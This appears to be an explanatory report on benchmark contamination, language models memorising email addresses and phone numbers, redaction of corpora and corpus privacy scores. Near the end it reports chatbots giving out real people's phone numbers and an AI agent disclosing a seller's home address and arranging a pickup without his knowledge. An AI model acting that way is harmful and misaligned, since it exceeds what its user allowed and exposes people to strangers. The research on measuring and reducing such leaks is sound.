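In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven benchmarks into the training data of new models. They repeated some questions more often than others and kept 10,000 out of training. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

| Parameters | Not in training | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
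|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Putting four copies of the test questions in the training data raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the two largest models' scores by nearly 16. The researchers had to filter the questions first, because all the benchmarks contained near-duplicates or questions whose text gave away the answer to another question. A leaked question can therefore also help a model answer others.

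These models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Many recent models are trained on ten or more times as many tokens per parameter, which shrinks the effect. With the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the standard ratio but had no measurable effect at 15 times that ratio.

Bordt and colleagues also inserted four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Scores rose by 17 points on average, but 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of the gain. *Train Once, Answer All*, a 2025 replication with 7 benchmarks, also found that the effect grows with the number of copies and fades with later training.

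Most of these benchmarks are multiple choice. A model has to retain much more to solve a problem that requires a written solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, but about 100 copies raised them to near the maximum. That is an extreme amount of repetition, since 100 copies make up about 2% of even the largest model's training data. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions and could not do the maths.

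Reworded questions can still raise scores in larger models. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were new versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without the 500 examples. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gap came from the comparison model getting worse late in training. The researchers also partly guessed how many reworded puzzles to include. They had found no versions of MuSR puzzles in the Olmo 3 data, so they used the rate they had estimated for MBPP.

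The MATH and MuSR results probably differ because the small models could only repeat solutions, while the larger ones could already reason and learned how this type of puzzle works. The stage of training may matter too. In the Hubble experiments, paraphrases of MMLU questions in the pretraining data did not help models answer the original questions. Leaks in fine-tuning data therefore seem to deserve more attention than a few copies early in pretraining, especially since fine-tuning data are much smaller and easier to search.

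### Why internal duplication says little about benchmarks

A corpus's duplication rate predicts its overlap with a test set drawn at random from it. Developers set aside such samples to measure how well a model predicts new text. In RealNews, where 13.6% of the training documents have near-duplicates, Lee and colleagues found that 14.4% of the set-aside documents had a near-duplicate in the training part. For Wiki-40B, the figures were 0.4% and 0.7%. The two rates in each corpus are similar because a random split often puts one copy of a document on each side.

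Benchmarks usually come from a different source, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them. One copy of a benchmark in the training corpus exposes every question without raising the duplication rate. Duplicates can also raise the rate without exposing any answers, as with the 1.8 million copies of a registration prompt in OSCAR.

DCLM shows that overlap can remain after deduplication. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that 0.13% of its 630 million rows, or about 800,000, share a 13-word sequence with a benchmark question. Many of these matches are probably harmless phrases or quotations. When the researchers removed all the matching rows and trained new models, the data-selection method they were testing kept its advantage, so leaked questions did not explain it.

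A very low overlap rate can still matter for a particular benchmark. *FLUX* (2026) found matches in only 243 of about 62 million documents, or four in a million, but these documents matched 517 test questions. Of those, 322 came from MMLU, which is about 2% of its roughly 14,000 questions and enough to change a close ranking between two models. In one of the fine-tuning datasets for Olmo 3, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The developers have since corrected this.

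Deduplication limits the damage from a leaked benchmark question, because if the corpus has 50 copies of the question, only one remains. To find out whether a question is in the corpus at all, a builder has to search for it. The result covers only the benchmarks included in the search, nine in the case of *FLUX*, and a benchmark published later needs a new search.

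## Testing whether models reproduce personal data from training

A scan can show that a phone number is in a training corpus, but not whether a model trained on that corpus will produce it. Researchers test this by giving a model some text and checking whether it continues with the right identifier. Two studies from 2026 got very different results. In one, a model completed 13.6% of identifiers exactly. In the other, the largest model completed about 1% of email addresses and 0.25% of phone numbers, and most of these correct completions seem to have been guesses.

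### Completing 483 real identifiers

Subramani and colleagues tested whether six Pythia models, all trained on the Pile, would reproduce 483 identifiers that the researchers had confirmed by hand while checking their detectors. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text that precedes each identifier in the Pile and had the model continue it. The table shows exact completions by the smallest model (160 million parameters) and the largest (6.9 billion). The counts are derived from the published percentages, and the approximate 95% intervals are calculated as if each row were a random sample.

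| Type | Tested | Smallest model | Largest model | Rate for the largest | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 214 | 5 | 42 | 19.6% | 15–25% |
| IP address | 127 | 6 | 18 | 14.2% | 9–21% |
| US or Canadian phone number | 61 | 1 | 2 | 3.3% | 1–11% |
| The same with +1 in front | 81 | 1 | 4 | 4.9% | 2–12% |

Larger models generally completed more email and IP addresses, though the rates were no higher at 6.9 billion parameters than at 2.8 billion. For phone numbers, the largest model's rates are based on six completions, too few to show whether size matters. The IP figure may overstate the risk to people, because some of the 18 completions could be addresses such as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. The printed detection rules don't exclude these addresses.

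The researchers also scored partial matches with their ParrotScore, a version of edit similarity. They divide the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the real identifier by the identifier's length, then subtract the result from 1. If the output is longer than the identifier, they use only the stretch that matches best.

Suppose the real address is ilse.brandt@example.org, which has 23 characters. If the model writes ilse.brandt@example.com, three characters are wrong and the score is 1 − 3/23, or 0.87. The output john.smith@example.org scores 0.57 because it shares the full stop in the username and everything from the @ sign onwards. It reveals where Ilse Brandt has her email account, which can be sensitive, but nobody could use it to write to her. With only ten tokens of preceding text, the largest model had an average score of 0.34. That average could come from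 a few perfect completions or from many wrong addresses with familiar endings, so the counts of exact matches are easier to interpret.

Partial matches can also come from guesses. The largest model got the area code right for 12 of the 61 ordinary phone numbers, but the full number for only two. A page about a plumber in Dallas probably lists a number with a Dallas area code, so a model could guess the area code without having been trained on that page.

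### Discounting what the prompt gives away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tried to distinguish memorized personal data from guesses. They tested three mGPT models on text in 32 languages from the models' training corpus, mC4 (the multilingual version of C4). They chose passages where an email address and a phone number appear near a name that clearly belongs with them, and gave the models the 100 tokens before each identifier. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 527 of roughly 49,000 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%).

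The researchers then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. They converted both texts to lower case, removed spaces and punctuation, and looked for the longest unbroken run of characters that the two texts share. For an email address, they did this separately for the username and the domain, leaving out endings such as .org:

overlap = (matching characters in username + matching characters in domain) / (all characters in both)

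Suppose the prompt ends with "Email Ilse Brandt at" and the right answer is ilse.brandt@example.org. All ten letters of "ilsebrandt" occur in the prompt, and the longest match for "example" is one letter out of seven, so the overlap is (10 + 1)/(10 + 7), or 0.65. If the same username is at Gmail, the overlap rises to 14/15, or 0.93, because "email" in the prompt contains "mail", four of the five letters of "gmail". If the answer is rower84@example.org, the overlap is only 2/14, or 0.14.

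The email addresses that the largest model completed had an average overlap of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it missed. It completed almost none of the addresses with an overlap below 0.5. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or a neighbouring extension. If a page gives 020 7946 0019 as the fax number, that number shares ten of the eleven digits of Ilse Brandt's number, in the right order, for an overlap of 0.91. French pages supplied half of the phone completions because they contained many such near-identical numbers.

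High overlap doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model can have memorised an address that is also easy to guess. Luo and colleagues got stronger evidence from a control, repeating the test on 16,826 passages whose email addresses do not occur in the training data. At any given level of overlap, the models completed these about as often as the ones they had trained on. Even with samples this large, a real difference of up to about 0.2 percentage points, or about 100 of the 49,000 addresses, could go unnoticed.

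A few completions are hard to explain as guesses. One Belarusian email address had no overlap with its prompt, and one English phone number had an overlap of only 0.20. These are better candidates for memorisation than the others, but there are too few to estimate a rate.

### Why the results differ

The two studies' rates for email addresses differ by a factor of 18. Language explains little of this difference, because the largest mGPT model completed 21 of 2,000 English addresses, or 1.05%, almost the same as its overall rate.

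Model size and corpus don't seem to explain the gap either. Luo and colleagues ran the same kind of test with GPT-J-6B, which is about as large as the largest Pythia model and was also trained on the Pile. The model completed 333 addresses, or 0.95%, from the Enron emails, a collection of company messages in the Pile. Enron is only one of the Pile's 22 sources, so its addresses may be unusually hard to complete, but the gap is so large that the way each team chose and counted its examples probably matters more.

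Subramani and colleagues drew their sample from matches, so an address that occurs 1,000 times was far more likely to be chosen than one that occurs once. If a corpus contained 1,000 email addresses that occur once and ten that occur 100 times each, and a model had memorised only those ten, a sample of matches would give a completion rate of about 50%, while a list of distinct addresses would give about 1%. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, but neither team reports how often its identifiers occur in the corpus. Luo and colleagues required a phone number and a clearly matching name nearby, which probably favoured contact pages over sources such as program files that all carry the same developer's address.

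The studies also differ in what they count as a leak. If an email thread or server log contains the same address twice within 80 tokens, the model can complete the second occurrence by copying the first. Subramani and colleagues count such a copy as a completion. Applying the overlap measure to their 66 exact completions would show how many could be copies or guesses. A smaller difference is that Luo and colleagues limited each output to 15 tokens, so their models could not complete the longest addresses, even memorised ones.

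Both results are probably right for what they measure. The 19.6% is the chance of an exact completion for an email match in one sample, whatever the reason. The near-zero rate at low overlap is a better guide to whether mGPT memorised hard-to-guess addresses, but it leaves out every address built from a person's name, including those with a domain that nobody could guess.

### Tests with a matched control

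A better way to separate guesses from memory is to compare the model with one that never trained on the record. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) split a dataset in half at random and trained one model on each half in the same way. For each token of a sensitive passage, they subtracted the second model's log-probability from the first model's.

Suppose the model trained on Ilse Brandt's record gives her username a probability of 0.6 and her domain 0.5, while the other model gives them 0.6 and 0.01. If each part is a single token, the score is 0 for the username, which both models could guess, and ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.9, for the domain. Only the domain therefore counts as memorised, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 on the overlap measure would have excluded the whole address. The method requires each record to be in one half only. If copies of a record are in both halves, both models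 can memorise it and the difference disappears.

The tests used models fine-tuned on student essays with real personal details, invented job applications, and medical cases with invented patient numbers. Models memorised more when the training set was smaller, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) was higher, or training continued after performance on new text had stopped improving. Stopping at that point prevented much of the memorisation but was least effective for rare, unpredictable details in otherwise ordinary text, such as most email addresses and phone numbers. When training stopped at that point, larger models did not consistently memorise more, unlike in the Pythia results.

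The number of identifiers in a dataset can be a poor guide to how strongly a model will memorise each one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues made 20 of 2,000 training examples depend on random four-digit numbers, which a model could learn only by memorising them. The models memorised these numbers far more strongly than when they trained on the 20 examples alone. The other 1,980 examples kept improving the model for several more passes through the data, and each pass exposed it to the numbers again. Fine-tuning on a dataset with sparse identifiers can therefore lead a model to retain each one better. Pretraining usually involves fewer passes, so the effect there may be smaller.

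Researchers can also plant invented secrets, which leave less room for doubt because a model can't have learned them anywhere else. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Some training examples required the model to include a four-digit code in its reply. The customer's message contained the code in one version and had it blacked out in the other.

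The researchers then removed the code from the message and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how likely the model was to write them. When the code had been visible during training, the model had learned to copy it and had stored almost nothing, so the typical correct code ranked no better than about 4,350th after 64 repetitions, which is close to chance. When the code had been hidden, the typical correct code ranked first after only 16 repetitions.

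This suggests that a model may not need to memorise an identifier that appears a few lines earlier. The result doesn't apply directly to pretraining, because in these experiments the model learned to predict only its reply. In pretraining, it learns to predict the whole document, including the first mention of every phone number.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that how well a model memorizes one secret can depend on the other secrets in its training data. When every planted code occurred four times, the typical correct code ranked about 970th, but codes that occurred four times ranked first when the training data also contained codes that occurred more often. The risk to one customer can therefore depend on how much similar data there is about other customers, and adding up the risks record by record would miss this.

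The best controlled evidence on pretraining comes from the invented biographies in the Hubble experiments. Wei and colleagues found that when a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, tests could recover personal details from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with nearly 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell considerably if the tester knew only the person's name. Models trained on reworded biographies could also answer questions about a person in a form that was not in the training data. Word-for-word tests can therefore miss facts that a model has stored, and they also count some guesses as memory.

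### Whether a correct guess does less harm

If a chatbot gives Ilse Brandt's number to a stranger who then calls her at night, the harm to her is about the same whether the model memorised the number or inferred it. The distinction matters more for how likely such a disclosure is and what anyone can do about it.

When Luo and colleagues gave the largest mGPT model a person's name, sometimes with another contact detail, it produced the right email address about once in 1,700 attempts. More than 80% of the correct addresses were Gmail addresses, and the model probably built most of them from the person's name. Anyone could guess such an address without a model and test it by sending one message. A memorised number is more dangerous because it is much harder to guess.

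Deleting Ilse Brandt's page from the corpus before training prevents the model from memorising her number from that page, but the model can still build her email address from her name because it learns the pattern from millions of other people's addresses.

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) proposes treating a fact about a person as personal data in a model if the model has learned to link the person, a property and a value well enough for someone to recover the link. For example, Ilse Brandt's phone number would count if the model had learned to link her name and the property "phone number" to 020 7946 0018 this well. An email address that the model built for her from common naming patterns arguably would not count, because the model would have learned nothing about her in particular.

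This distinction is less reassuring when the information is sensitive. *Position* (2025) discusses models that infer someone's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation that contains no identifiers. It treats such inference as a separate privacy problem from memorisation and finds that only 5.8% of the published work it surveyed addresses inference of this kind.

*Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) explains the harm using contextual integrity, the idea that information should stay within the setting in which people shared it. The treasurer's clubmates may know about her hip operation from the rowing club's page. If a model infers the operation from her posts about physiotherapy and tells an employer, the information has left that setting, even though the model never memorised a sentence about it.

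### Evidence from deployed chatbots

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report that earlier researchers obtained verbatim training text, including contact details, from GPT-2 and a commercial chatbot. Outsiders can rarely measure how often this happens without access to the training data, but developers can test their own models. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that Google used planted secrets in its evaluation of PaLM 2, and tested whether Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 reproduced passages from their training data.

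Most public evidence about current products consists of individual cases. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a man named Fernando whose phone number Gemini and ChatGPT gave out by mistake. Between August and October, he received at least eight calls or messages from people trying to reach cosmetic clinics or online pharmacies. Gizmodo (2026), drawing on an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, mentions a software developer in Israel who began getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number.

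These cases show harm, but they don't establish that the numbers came from training data. Gizmodo describes that explanation as an assumption. A chatbot may have memorised a number and attached it to the wrong business, misread a web page during a search, or invented a plausible number that happens to belong to somebody. If the chatbot invented the number, removing every phone number from the corpus would not have protected Fernando. Researchers at the University of Washington are studying how people can use chatbots to find individuals' personal information (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, 2026).

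AI agents can also disclose personal data while carrying out tasks for their users. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, October 2026) reported that Meta's Muse agent, acting for a Facebook Marketplace seller, gave his home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. The agent did not need to have memorised the address in training, so a corpus scan could not have predicted the disclosure.

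### How far a count predicts disclosure

The Pile has an estimated 12.6 million correct email matches. If a model of about 6 or 7 billion parameters completes 19.6% of them, as in the Pythia sample, it would reproduce roughly 2.5 million when given the preceding text. At GPT-J's rate on the Enron emails, it would reproduce about 120,000 from the same count, roughly a twentieth as many. Neither rate comes from a representative sample of the whole Pile, and many of the completions would be guesses or repeats of the same address.

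Models also produce real email addresses without being given any text about the person. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), GPT-J-6B produced an average of 374 distinct addresses from the Enron emails over 5,000 attempts with no personal details in the prompt. Luo and colleagues got only 140 real email addresses from the largest mGPT model in 640,000 attempts. Some of the Enron addresses may be chance combinations of a common name and the company's usual format. Even so, the contrast suggests that a model is more likely to produce addresses from a large, uniform set of messages than from scattered web pages, a difference that a total count would not show.

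A count of the identifiers in a corpus, once adjusted for false matches and missed identifiers, gives an upper limit on how many identifiers of those types a model could have memorised from it. If the corpus actually contains no phone numbers, the model can't have memorised any from it. When the count is above zero, it is a poor guide to how many the model will retain. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists both rare and duplicated sequences among the texts that models tend to memorise, and a total count doesn't distinguish between them. A list of distinct identifiers with the number of copies of each would be more useful, but how many the model retains also depends on how the developer trains it.

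To measure a disclosure rate, a developer has to test the finished model on identifiers from the corpus and on similar identifiers that the model never trained on, matched for overlap with the prompt. If the model completes 30 of 1,000 identifiers from the corpus and 22 of 1,000 others, the difference is 0.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.2 points, so the whole difference could be due to chance. With 10,000 identifiers in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.2 points, which would be good evidence that the model had memorised some identifiers from the corpus.

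## Removing or replacing what was found

A corpus builder who finds personal data can delete the whole document, delete the passage containing the match, or replace only the match. Suppose a rowing club's website has this sentence: "Ilse Brandt, the junior coach who broke her leg when the boathouse roof collapsed, is on 020 7946 0018 or ilse.brandt@example.org." The table shows what each method leaves if the detector finds the phone number and email address.

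| Method | What remains |
|---|---|
| Delete the document | Nothing from the page |
| Delete the passage | The page without this sentence |
| Replace with a tag | "Ilse Brandt, the junior coach who broke her leg when the boathouse roof collapsed, is on PHONE_NUMBER or EMAIL_ADDRESS." |
| Replace with a generic value | The same, but ending "is on +49 123 45678910 or name@beispiel.de." |
| Replace with a realistic invented value | The same, but ending "is on 020 7946 0352 or marta.lind@example.net." |

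### What each method costs

Deleting the document removes everything it reveals about Ilse Brandt, including details that no detector would recognise, but it also removes the rest of the text. The loss varies by source. C4 has roughly one email address per 48 documents, so deleting every document with an address would remove at most about 2% of them. Most research papers include an author's email address, so the same rule would remove most of a collection of papers.

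Deleting the passage keeps the rest of the page but can leave a gap in the argument or story. Deleting only the matched text can leave a broken sentence, such as one that ends "is on or", and the model then learns from it.

Kandpal and colleagues replaced personal data with tags in the Common Pile. Tags are easy to count, and readers can see where something is missing, but a model may learn to write the tag where a phone number belongs. Langlais and colleagues decided against tags and deletion for Common Corpus because both change the format of the text. They suggest this could make a model worse at handling real contact details, but they don't present it as a measured effect.

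For the German Commons, Gienapp and colleagues replaced each type of personal data with one fixed value, so that sentences would keep their structure. Every card number becomes 4242 4242 4242 4242, a Visa test number, and every phone number becomes an invalid German one. They published the list of values so that later users can find and replace them. However, a model may learn these values and give name@beispiel.de to somebody who wants a real address.

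Common Corpus replaces personal data with realistic invented values instead of tags. These values keep the variety of real text and help to hide identifiers that the detector missed. With its standard settings, Presidio found phone numbers in only 55–60% of the texts that had them, and Langlais and colleagues raised this to 85% with their own patterns. Most phone numbers in the corpus are therefore fake and a reader can't easily tell which, whereas with tags every remaining number would be an original. A model can still memorise the original numbers.

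An invented value can also belong to a real person. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) describes a filter that redraws a value, up to 50 times, if it shares a word with the personal data in the training set. After filtering, 1,877 values from Faker, a program that generates realistic names and addresses, still shared a word, usually a common one such as an email domain or state name. Using made-up words instead avoided the problem completely, but "Parker Friesen" became "Luleh Adefagam" and "4:56 PM" became "7:66 PM".

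Some builders replace only part of an identifier, but the part they keep may be the easiest for a model to reproduce. Subramani and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9b got the first or second number of an IP address right in about 32% of cases and the whole address right in 14%.

### What still identifies the person

All three kinds of replacement leave Ilse Brandt's name, job and accident in the text. A name detector could remove the name, but a neighbour or someone searching a local newspaper's archive could still work it out from the job and the accident. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) distinguishes direct identifiers, which are enough to identify somebody, from information that identifies them indirectly. Language models make the indirect kind easier to exploit. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes an earlier system that extracts revealing details from anonymous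 text, searches for people who fit them and compares the best candidates.

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured how much information survives the removal of personal data. For one dataset, patient descriptions from American medical exam questions, they split each description into single facts and gave a simulated attacker three of those facts, reworded. The attacker searched the cleaned dataset for the best match, and a language model judged how much of the original description the matching record revealed. After cleaning with Microsoft Azure's removal tool, the attacker could still recover 74% of the information.

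That figure doesn't mean that an attacker could name 74% of the patients. The attacker already knew three facts about each one, and exam questions usually have few names or numbers to remove. Most of what survived was medical content that a user of the dataset would want to keep, which also makes the problem hard to solve. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that nobody can fully specify in advance which text is private, so a builder may remove too little or nearly everything.

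Before fine-tuning models on records of invented patients, Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's Privacy Filter to replace names, addresses and other identifiers with tags. The filter left in the made-up drug names, which the researchers had deliberately planted as the secret. Drug names aren't conventional identifiers, so the filter wasn't built to catch them. The models generally learned them about as well from the filtered records as from the untouched ones. In one comparison, the models trained on filtered records leaked slightly more, perhaps because uniform tags made the remaining text easier to learn.

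Rewriting worked better. Zhao and colleagues had a language model substitute plausible fictional details for any rare enough to identify a patient, and leave common medical information unchanged. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the planted drug names stayed hard to predict even after 64 copies. A plain paraphrase was less effective because it can keep the name.

The rewriter has to process every record, which takes a lot of computation for a large corpus, and it can introduce errors. In the researchers' own example, it replaced the made-up drug with imatinib, a real leukaemia drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model trained on such records could learn false medical information. Another language model could rank the rewritten datasets accurately by privacy, but the datasets it rated higher for quality tended to produce worse models.

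### Damage from false matches

Replacement also changes text that was never personal. The 2026 audit of the Pile by Subramani and colleagues implies that replacing all 25.6 million matches would alter about 8.3 million harmless strings. These are a very small part of the corpus, but the damage would be concentrated in code, tables and scientific text, where exact numbers matter.

A phone number detector may match 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer. Replacing it with a tag in a line of code such as `if total > 2147483647` stops the code from running, which a programmer would notice at once. If the replacement is an invented phone number, the code still runs but does the wrong thing. An invented value in a table of measurements also looks like real data, while a tag is easy to spot. Tags are therefore safer than realistic values for technical text, if the builder has to replace anything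 there at all. Kandpal and colleagues did not apply this step to program code, but they did apply it to readable text extracted from web pages in their code collection.

Web addresses need similar care. The German Commons includes documentation files from software projects, and Gienapp and colleagues replaced every web address they detected with the same example address. That makes an instruction to download a program from a particular site useless, and few of these links would have identified a private person.

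### Ripple effects

Removing one person's data can change what a model reveals about someone else. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text in which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron collection, each once. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets from the web and counted the inserted addresses in its output.

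The first experiment used ten models. Each was trained on all the addresses the previous model had, plus some new ones. The model with half of the addresses revealed 57, and the model with all of them revealed 283. The new addresses account for only part of this rise. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model with more addresses also revealed more of the older ones, and the number revealed from the first tenth of the addresses rose more than sevenfold. These comparisons reuse the same ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 45 separate experiments would be.

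The second experiment simulated removal requests. The researchers deleted every address the model had generated, trained again from the same starting point and repeated the same prompts. The new model generated addresses that the first had not. The prompts produced no more addresses after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether chance differences between training runs could explain this, the researchers trained five more models without deleting anything. These generated fewer addresses than the models trained after a deletion.

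The original model could already predict the newly exposed addresses fairly easily. Similar names also play a part. During continued training, the model began to output 177 addresses some time after it had trained on them. When the researchers removed later text with matching names and trained again, the model output only 10 of them.

The two experiments are consistent, because removing personal data can reduce the total number of leaks while raising a particular person's risk. If a developer retrains without Ilse Brandt's address, the new model can't memorise it from that dataset, but it may reveal a clubmate's address that the old model never produced. This risk is a good reason to test the retrained model on everyone still in the data, but a poor reason to refuse her request, since keeping her data would expose her for the sake of someone nobody can identify in advance. The experiments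 didn't test removing one address from trillions of tokens, where the effect may be much weaker.

### Randomised replacement during fine-tuning

If repetition drives memorisation, a builder could keep the first occurrence of each email address and change only the repeats. Joshi and Smith (2025) tried this in *Randomized Masked Finetuning* on 10,000 Enron emails with 24,480 different addresses, one of which occurred 879 times. In each repeat, they kept one part of the address (the first name, last name or domain) and replaced the others with random ones, so kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org.

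They compared this with a form of deduplication that removes email headers with repeated addresses and keeps the body of the message. The table gives averages over the training of GPT-2-XL. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The numbers of addresses are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training data | Addresses extracted | Reported reduction | Perplexity on other Enron emails | Reported increase |
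|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.308% (about 75) | – | 6.43 | – |
| Randomised replacement | 0.049% (about 12) | 80.81% | 6.80 | 5.73% |
| Repeated headers removed | 0.084% (about 21) | 69.38% | 7.96 | 23.85% |

Both methods clearly reduced extraction, but their results differ by only about nine addresses. The gap in perplexity is larger, probably because the test emails have headers and the third model had trained on far fewer headers. That model had the lowest perplexity of the three on Wikipedia and general web text, but all three predicted this text so poorly that the ranking means little.

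Randomised replacement can reduce memorisation, but it does not remove the personal data, since all 24,480 real addresses are still in the training set. Joshi and Smith did not test the obvious alternative of also replacing the first occurrence.

### Redact first, then deduplicate

Suppose a directory has two pages that both read "Emergency plumber in London. Open day and night, no call-out charge. Ring 020 7946 0018 for a free quote today", except that the second gives the number as 020 7946 0735. They share 11 of 21 distinct five-word sequences, a Jaccard similarity of 0.52, so a near-duplicate search with a threshold of 0.8 keeps both. If the corpus builder then replaces each phone number with the same tag, the pages become identical. A directory with 5,000 such pages would leave 5,000 identical copies in the deduplicated corpus.

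Redacting first avoids this, and Kandpal and colleagues did so. Gienapp and colleagues used the reverse order, which probably made little difference because their sources contained so little personal data.

Redacting before removing duplicates can make the duplicates harder to find if the replacements are realistic invented values. If the program draws a new phone number for each page, two exact copies of a page become different and an exact search no longer matches them. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* keeps replacements consistent within a record, but copies in separate records could still get different values. Inserting tags first, removing duplicates, and then replacing the remaining tags with invented values avoids this problem.

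Redacting first also means scanning copies that the builder will soon delete. Removing exact duplicates from the Pile would eliminate 35% of its documents, which would save considerable time if the detector is a slow model. A builder can remove exact copies, redact what is left, and then search for duplicates again.

### Scanning again

Running the same detector again after redaction does not show how much personal data it missed, because it misses the same items both times. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 phone numbers and the detector finds 850, which the builder replaces with tags. A second scan finds nothing, although 150 numbers remain. The second scan would also find nothing if the detector had found only 300 numbers the first time and left 700 in the corpus.

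The second scan tests whether the replacement software worked. If it finds a match, the software may have skipped some files, or deleting a piece of text may have joined two strings into a new match. Generic or invented replacement values will also produce many matches, even if the software worked, because they look like real identifiers. The builder can exclude generic values from the results because they are known strings. To exclude invented values, the builder needs a record of where each one was inserted. This record should omit the original values, or it would become a list of the personal data that was replaced.

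To find out what the detector missed, the builder needs a different method, such as reading a random sample, planting invented identifiers before redaction or running a detector with different rules. If a second detector finds 90 real phone numbers in the redacted text, the first one missed at least 90, and probably more, since both may overlook the same unusual formats.

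## Turning counts into a corpus score

A scan of a corpus produces several counts, including matches, documents with a match and distinct strings. A corpus score turns some of these counts into a number or grade for comparing corpora. Two careful people can rank two corpora in opposite orders from the same scans, because the ranking depends on what they count, what they divide by and which errors they correct.

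### Two corpora, four comparisons

Suppose a buyer scans two invented corpora for email addresses.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens | 500 million | 500 million |
| Email matches | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Documents with a match | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Distinct matched strings | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Precision | 0.9 | 0.4 |

These counts support at least four scores, each of which answers a different question.

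| Score | A | B | Looks worse | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without a match | 99% | 92% | B | What share of documents would remain if the builder deleted every document with a match? |
| Matches per million tokens | 80 | 40 | A, by a factor of 2 | How many passages would redaction software change in a given amount of text? |
| Correct matches per million tokens | 72 | 16 | A, by a factor of 4.5 | How many of the real addresses in a given amount of text did the detector find? |
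| Distinct matched strings | 2,000 | 15,000 | B, by a factor of 7.5 | At most how many different addresses did the detector find? |

The last row overstates the difference between the corpora. Only 8,000 of B's matches are correct (20,000 × 0.4), so at most 8,000 of its 15,000 strings are real addresses. The other 12,000 matches are false, but even if each is a different string, the remaining 3,000 strings are real addresses. A has at most 2,000 real addresses, so B still contains more.

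A buyer who worries about how many people the corpus exposes should therefore prefer A, but one who worries about memorisation should probably prefer B, because A's strings occur 20 times each on average.

### Documents, tokens or people

The share of clean documents depends heavily on document length. A's documents average 500 tokens and B's average 5,000, so each of B's has more room for an address. If B's owner cut every document into ten pieces without splitting any address, the 20,000 matches would fall in 8,000 to 20,000 of the million pieces. The clean share would rise from 92% to between 98% and 99.2%, although the text would be the same.

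Dividing by the number of tokens avoids this problem, but it's easy to get wrong. Elazar and colleagues multiply the number of matches by precision and divide by the token count, but they appear to have mixed up the token counts of three of their ten corpora.

| Corpus | Published email addresses per million tokens | Recalculated from their own totals |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3 | 50 |
| OSCAR | 409 | 132 |
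| mC4-en | 423 | 74 |

C4 and OSCAR differ by less than a factor of three, but the published rates make C4 look more than a hundred times cleaner. OSCAR also has a higher rate than mC4-en, the English part of mC4, although the published rates put mC4-en slightly higher.

Neither documents nor tokens are people. Distinct addresses come closer, but one person can have three addresses and thirty colleagues can share one. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, count people directly. They labelled 7,040 facts about 1,712 people in 675 court judgments and synthetic online texts, anonymised documents from both groups with several tools, and had a language model infer what it could from the results. If O is the number of facts about a person in the original text and A is the number the model can still infer, their two scores for a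 document are:

collective protection = 1 − (sum of A over all people) / (sum of O over all people)

individual protection = average of (1 − A/O) over all people

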